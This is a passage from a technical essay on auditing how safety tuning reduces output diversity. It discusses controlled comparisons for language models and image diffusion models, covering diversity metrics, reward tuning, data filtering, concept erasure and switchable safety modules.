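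It is also slightly unclear which models the diversity scores describe. One passage says that all the preference-tuned models were trained on general and safety data together. Another says that the differences in diversity are small because the model was trained only on instruction data. The scores probably come from the safety-trained models, because the false-refusal rates listed beside them mostly match those in the safety results.

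Contrary to the paper's claim, the experiment does not isolate the effect of adding safety preference data, because the comparison model had no preference tuning. The models in the other rows of the table differ from the one in the first row in training method and in having received both general preference data and safety data. The experiment lacks a model trained by the same method on only the 9,686 general examples. The confidence intervals come from resampling prompts, so they don't account for differences between training runs.

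### How far the indirect evidence goes

A brief search found no published experiment that varies the safety data, holds the general fine-tuning data fixed, and reports output diversity on harmless prompts. One may exist, but for now any estimate of how much of the diversity loss on such prompts comes from safety tuning has to rely on indirect evidence.

The PPO result suggests that a model can become much safer without its ordinary answers losing much variety. However, the result comes from one old model, and two larger effects could have offset each other, with general preference data making the answers more varied and safety data making them less so. That seems unlikely, because preference tuning without a safety aim usually narrows output, but only running the missing arm could rule it out.

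The result also can't be used to calculate what share of the total diversity loss comes from safety tuning, because Janiak and colleagues report no diversity scores for the base model. Dividing DPO's loss of about 0.02 by the 0.21 that Olmo 3's non-reasoning model lost over its whole training wouldn't give a meaningful share, because the two studies used different models, prompts and encoders.

From the evidence, I think safety tuning accounts for a small part of the diversity loss on ordinary creative requests when developers mix modest amounts of safety data into a large general dataset. Researchers have shown that general fine-tuning causes large losses on these requests, but nobody has shown the same for safety data. I am much less confident about models whose last stage of training was mostly refusals, because they stop answering many harmless prompts.

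Zhang and colleagues have already done much of the work needed to test this. Their models share the same 9,000 harmless examples and differ only in how they learned to answer 1,000 harmful prompts, with three training runs for each version. Sampling these models repeatedly on story prompts would show whether stock refusals narrow harmless writing more than varied safety replies do. Adding a model trained on the 9,000 harmless examples alone would show the effect of the safety data. Adding another with a fixed sentence attached to 1,000 harmless requests would show how much of that effect depends on safety content. The models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the researchers have published their code.

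## Applying the same controls to image models

Developers often fine-tune image generators only to make the pictures more attractive, so these models show how much fine-tuning can reduce diversity when it has no safety goal. Some safety methods for image models are also easier to isolate than safety tuning in a chat model, because a developer can train with and without a data filter or switch off a safety component.

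### How diffusion models make images

Most of these generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. During training, software mixes a real image x₀ with random noise ε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The number ᾱ_t falls from near 1 to near 0 as the step t rises, so images at later steps contain more noise. The model learns to predict the noise ε from the noisy image and a caption. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, often over 25 to 50 steps. The early denoising steps set the composition, background and pose, and the later ones add detail, as Sorokin, Nakhodnov and colleagues explain in *ImageReFL* (2025).

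Different starting noise produces different pictures for the same prompt. An auditor can give two models the same prompts and starting noise and compare their outputs picture by picture.

### Measuring variety in images

Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS), despite its name, measures how much two images differ. It compares the features a neural network extracts from each image at matching positions, so moving a dog from one side of the picture to the other can raise the score even if nothing else changes. An auditor averages the score over all pairs of images for a prompt.

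DreamSim, which combines three image encoders, depends less on exact position. Its developers tuned it on people's judgments of which images look alike. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) averages the squared distance between DreamSim embeddings over all pairs of images for the same prompt.

The Vendi score works on image features as it does on text, but the auditor has to check which images were used to calculate it. Liu and colleagues generated 40 images for each of 40 prompts and report a score of 79 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image model. A Vendi score can't exceed the number of images, so a score of 79 must come from images pooled across prompts, and it combines variety within each prompt with differences between prompts.

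Recall measures how much of a reference set, usually real images, a model covers. Each generated image is surrounded by a sphere in feature space, just large enough to reach a fixed number of its nearest neighbours, and recall is the share of reference images that fall inside at least one sphere. Liu and colleagues instead use images from the base model as the reference, so the base model scores 1 by construction. In their results, CADS, a method that adds noise to the prompt's embedding during image generation, raised DreamSim diversity from 0.75 to 0.78 and the Vendi score from 79 to 83, yet recall fell to 0.66. Recall against the base model can therefore fall because a model makes different images, even if they are more varied. Using real images avoids tying the score to the base model's outputs, but recall then measures coverage of the world rather than what fine-tuning removed.

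For pictures of people, an auditor should also count how often each group appears, because embedding distance may miss a change in these counts. If a model used to draw 50 women in 100 pictures of doctors and now draws 20, the distance may stay almost the same because the rooms and poses still vary. The group labels record how people look to an annotator or classifier, so a person should check a sample.

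### Why FID can't measure diversity alone

The Fréchet inception distance (FID), a standard score for image generators, compares the features of generated images with those of a reference set:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^(1/2) )

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average features of the two sets, Σ₁ and Σ₂ are their covariance matrices, which describe how the features spread out, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID is better. FID rises if the pictures get worse, change style or become less varied, so it can't separate these causes by itself.

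With one feature, the formula becomes (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where σ is the standard deviation. Suppose the reference images have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. A model whose images have a mean of 1 and the same standard deviation has an FID of 1. A model whose images have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 also has an FID of 1, though its images have half the spread.

To isolate spread, Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, propose the spectral covariance distance:

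SCD = Σ_i (λ₁ᵢ − λ₂ᵢ)²

The λ values are the variances along each set's main directions. In the one-feature example, SCD is 0 for the shifted model and (4 − 1)² = 9 for the narrower one. Because the differences are squared, a model with too much spread also gets a high score, so an auditor has to check whether the spread grew or shrank.

FID is also a poor measure of how much images generated from the same prompt vary. Sorokin and colleagues sampled a tuned version of the larger model Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) in two ways that gave almost equal same-prompt diversity (0.233 and 0.232) but very different FIDs (42.2 and 29.0). An auditor who relied on FID would have wrongly reported a large difference in diversity.

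### Tuning for looks

Liu and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the newer 3.5 Medium with each of two reward models, PickScore and HPSv2, which predict people's preferences between images. They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that generates several images for each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. They also tested GRPO with a KL penalty, as well as their own method, DRIFT, which rewards an image partly for differing from the others in its group.

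| DreamSim diversity | Base | GRPO | GRPO with KL penalty | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, PickScore | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, HPSv2 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, HPSv2 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

GRPO removed between 40% and 49% of the base model's diversity. Safety can't explain the PickScore losses, because PickScore was trained on people's choices of which picture they liked better. Liu and colleagues even warn that tuning on it may make a model produce more sexual or otherwise unsuitable images.

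The KL penalty recovered little, though its coefficient was only 0.001. DRIFT recovered more but still lost 23% to 31%, and its DreamSim results are somewhat inflated because its training uses DreamSim distance as a reward. These losses come from a fairly extreme setup in which the training prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.5 covered just 45 common animals. The study lists one training seed per setup.

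Jena and colleagues argue that a model trained without regularization inevitably collapses, because a model free to produce any distribution maximises its average reward by always making the single highest-scoring image. The proof is sound under those assumptions, but many images might tie for the highest score, and real training stops before the optimum.

#### Failing to vary on request

*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested another open model, FLUX.1 Dev, before and after tuning on the reward model HPS-v2.1. Its benchmark, DivGenBench, has 800 prompts each for faces, art styles, layouts and tone.

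Face similarity is the average cosine similarity between embeddings of the generated faces. Style coverage estimates how much of a collection of paintings the generated images match, relative to a sample of real paintings. Layout variety is one minus the average overlap of objects' positions across images generated from the same prompt. Tone variety is the sum of the standard deviations of brightness, contrast and saturation.

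| Model | Reward | Face similarity (lower is more varied) | Style coverage | Layout variety | Tone variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX before tuning | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D²-Align (Chen and colleagues' method) | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

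The face prompts ask for people of different ages, ethnicities and features, and the style prompts name 27 different styles. A loss of diversity on these prompts means the model has stopped varying its pictures when asked to, which is closer to a loss of steerability than to a change in defaults. Human evaluators also noticed the loss. When 20 of them picked the model that best delivered the requested variety of tone, they chose untuned FLUX 26.7% of the time and Flow-GRPO 7.7%.

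As with text, the tuning method alone does not explain the loss of diversity. Flow-GRPO lost much less diversity when Chen and colleagues repeated the training with CLIP score, which measures how well a picture fits its prompt, added to the reward. Its style coverage rose from 0.044 to 0.133, and its face similarity fell from 0.391 to 0.276, slightly below the untuned model's. But the same change made SRPO's faces more alike, raising similarity from 0.259 to 0.306.

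#### Where in the process variety disappears

Sorokin and colleagues found that much of the diversity loss happens in the early steps of image generation. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ReFL, which adjusts the model's weights to raise a reward but sends the learning signal through only one late step of each run. They measured same-prompt diversity as the average cosine distance between embeddings. It was 0.172 when the tuned model ran all 40 steps and 0.220 when the original model ran the first 10 and the tuned model ran the rest. For SDXL, using the original model for the first 20 steps raised diversity from 0.153 to 0.232.

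The swap also changed a sampling setting. The original model ran with classifier-free guidance, which pushes a picture closer to its prompt, and the tuned model ran without it. Guidance usually narrows output, so it probably did not produce the gain, but an audit should hold guidance constant, as it would temperature for text.

Sorokin and colleagues' full method, ImageReFL, trains the model to finish real images with added noise, so that the original model can make most of the generation steps. In a user study with 20 participants, ImageReFL won between 68.5% and 77.3% of diversity comparisons with plain ReFL. The embedding scores also rose in every setup. However, the paper's tables leave out the untuned models, so they don't show how much diversity ReFL loses in total.

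An auditor could use the same swap to study safety tuning. If a safety-tuned image model regains its variety when a control model runs the first few generation steps, the safety tuning has mainly changed composition and subject. The test resembles giving two language models the same opening words.

### Comparing models at matched reward

Tuning tends to raise reward and lower diversity together, so a method can seem to protect diversity because it has hardly changed the model. SRPO may be an example, since its faces and styles were more varied than FLUX's but its reward was 0.296, below FLUX's 0.310 before tuning. DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO reached over 0.36 and trained for 300 steps, compared with 20 for SRPO, although a step involves different work in each method. The table doesn't show how varied SRPO's pictures would be at a reward of 0.36.

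Researchers can handle this by saving checkpoints throughout training and comparing the methods' diversity where their rewards are equal. They can also match diversity and compare reward. Exact matches are rare, so Liu and colleagues say they chose DRIFT checkpoints that were slightly higher on the matched score than the competing method. This puts DRIFT at a disadvantage, since further training usually reduces diversity.

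Their headline result, that DRIFT gives 3.88% to 81.42% higher diversity at matched reward, is harder to interpret. These percentages are averages from a table. In that table, for Stable Diffusion 1.5 with PickScore, DRIFT's reward is 0.92, while its trained competitors' rewards are between 0.55 and 0.65. Either the rewards were not matched, or a single row combines scores from different checkpoints. DRIFT probably does better either way, but the size of its advantage at equal reward is uncertain.

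Sorokin and colleagues instead matched on diversity when they compared ImageReFL with a sampling method from Jena and colleagues that shifts gradually from the original model to the tuned one. The match was loose. On SDXL with HPSv2.1 as the reward, the gradual method scored 0.233 for diversity and ImageReFL scored 0.212, so some of ImageReFL's advantage in picture quality may have come from its lower diversity.

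Using the same KL coefficient for every model does not replace matching the models on their results. In Jena and colleagues' experiments, SDXL made its best-looking pictures with a coefficient of 10, while the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4 did best at 0.1 and broke down at the higher values.

In an audit of safety tuning, models would usually be matched on safety. Suppose one model learns from stock refusals and another from varied ones, and both become equally safe. The difference in their diversity on harmless prompts is then the loss caused by the stock wording. This comparison shows which method loses less diversity, but not how much of the total loss comes from safety tuning. Measuring that share requires a control model that has finished all its training except safety tuning, because a developer who drops safety tuning won't stop the remaining training early to match a score.

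### Safety methods and their controls

#### Filtering the training data

Before training DALL·E 2, its 2022 image generator, OpenAI removed violent and sexual images from the data. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) compares models trained with and without the filter. For some prompts, the model trained on filtered data produced more images of men and fewer of women. Filtering cut the frequency of "woman" in the training captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suggested that women appeared more often in the sexual images and that the filter itself might be biased.

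Comparing the filtered model with an unfiltered control gives good causal evidence that a safety measure can affect outputs for harmless prompts, but it doesn't establish a general loss of diversity. For example, if filtering reduced the share of women in pictures of teachers from 70% to 60%, the mix would become more even. Group counts describe this kind of effect better than an overall diversity score.

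OpenAI's remedy was to give the remaining images different weights in training. It trained a classifier to tell filtered data from unfiltered data and gave more weight to images that looked typical of the unfiltered set. If q is the probability that an image came from the unfiltered set, and the classifier saw equal amounts of both, the appropriate weight is

w = q / (1 − q)

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pictures of women and 1,000 of men, and a filter leaves 860 and 940. Weights of about 1.16 for the women and 1.06 for the men restore the original balance, but not the deleted pictures. If the filter removed nearly every beach scene with a woman in it, the model will train more often on the few that remain, but they will be no more varied.

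A placebo for a safety filter is a filter that removes the same number of images for a reason unrelated to safety. The auditor also has to start from an unfiltered base model, or the comparison won't measure the safety filter's effect.

#### Training on safety feedback

*Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2023) adapts DPO to diffusion models. In its method, D3PO, the model generates two images for a prompt, and a person chooses the one that better meets a goal. Training then makes the denoising steps that produced the preferred image more likely, relative to the original model, and the other image's steps less likely. Updating one step at a time avoids storing the gradients for a whole run, which would take over 100 gigabytes of memory.

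This method has been applied to several goals, including safer images, more attractive images, fewer deformed hands and bodies, and a closer match to the prompt. An auditor could therefore train one copy of a model on choices people made for safety and another on choices made for a different goal, using the same prompts, number of choices and training steps, then compare the variety of their images on harmless prompts. Since the method stays the same, a difference would come from what people were choosing for.

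The non-safety goal should not itself reduce variety. Yang and colleagues also trained models to make images that compress into smaller files, and the pictures had less detail and simpler backgrounds. Safety tuning would look harmless next to that control because the control had also lost variety. Fixing deformed hands seems a better goal, since it targets a specific fault without requiring plainer pictures. The auditor should also count only pairs in which the two pictures differ on the goal being trained. If both pictures are safe, a safety label on that pair is close to random, though an annotator may still clearly prefer the hands in one of them.

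#### Erasing concepts

Some developers try to remove a concept from a model. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota and colleagues, 2023) fine-tunes a model so that, when a prompt names the concept, the predicted noise moves away from the original model's prediction for that concept. To check for damage elsewhere, the study used ordinary captions from COCO, a large collection of photographs, and relied mainly on FID and CLIP score.

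Those tests measure picture quality and match to the prompt. They can't show whether 20 pictures of a dog have become more alike, because every picture might be sharp and clearly show a dog. Comparing each new picture with the original model's picture from the same starting noise wouldn't show this either. It measures how much the model changed, and all 20 pictures could change without becoming more similar to each other.

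The study provides a natural control because it applies the same method to nudity, artists' styles and everyday objects such as churches. An auditor could compare a model with nudity erased to one with churches erased by sampling both repeatedly on prompts unrelated to either subject. A second set of prompts should cover harmless subjects close to nudity, such as swimmers or classical statues, where spillover seems most likely.

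#### A safety module that switches off

A developer can put all the safety tuning into a separate LoRA module and add it to the general model's weights:

θ = θ_general + a · θ_safety

Setting a = 1 turns the module on, and setting a = 0 restores the general model exactly. If the developer trained the module last and left the other weights unchanged, the auditor can compare the two settings to measure the safety share without retraining the general model. A second module of the same size, trained for the same number of steps on placebo data, would show how much of the difference depends on the safety content.

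Whether switching off the safety module works as a control depends on the training order. If the developer trained the general weights and the module together, each may have adapted to the other. In that case, the model with the module switched off would not be equivalent to one that never had safety tuning.

Jena and colleagues scale LoRA modules by values of a between 0 and 1 to trade reward against diversity. They prove that this is equivalent to penalizing distance from the original weights, assuming that the training objective is shaped like a simple bowl near the tuned model. Intermediate values of a are therefore a reasonable way to explore how diversity changes, but they don't reproduce a model trained on half as many safety examples.

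### What carries over to language models

The logic of these controls applies to text with little change. A language-model developer can train on filtered and unfiltered data, use the same preference-tuning method for safety and for politeness, or keep safety tuning in a LoRA module. The LoRA module is probably the most practical option because an outside auditor with the weights could run the comparison in an afternoon.

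The size of the diversity losses in image models does not carry over to language models. The 40% to 49% loss under GRPO comes from optimizing small image models heavily for a single reward on narrow prompts, and DreamSim distances between images have no fixed relation to distances between text embeddings.

A chat model usually declines a harmful request in words, while an image model tuned for safety often draws something else, such as a clothed figure instead of a nude one, so its output may stay varied even on prompts where the safety tuning works perfectly. Many image products also run a separate filter that blocks a finished picture or replaces it with a blank one. The auditor has to count these blanks separately, as with stock refusals.

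The tests of early steps also need to be adapted for image models. Jena and colleagues point out that every token of a text is part of the answer, whereas only the last stage of denoising is the picture. An auditor can directly measure the variety of a language model's first words because they stay in the output, but an image model's early steps can change without leaving a direct trace in the final image.
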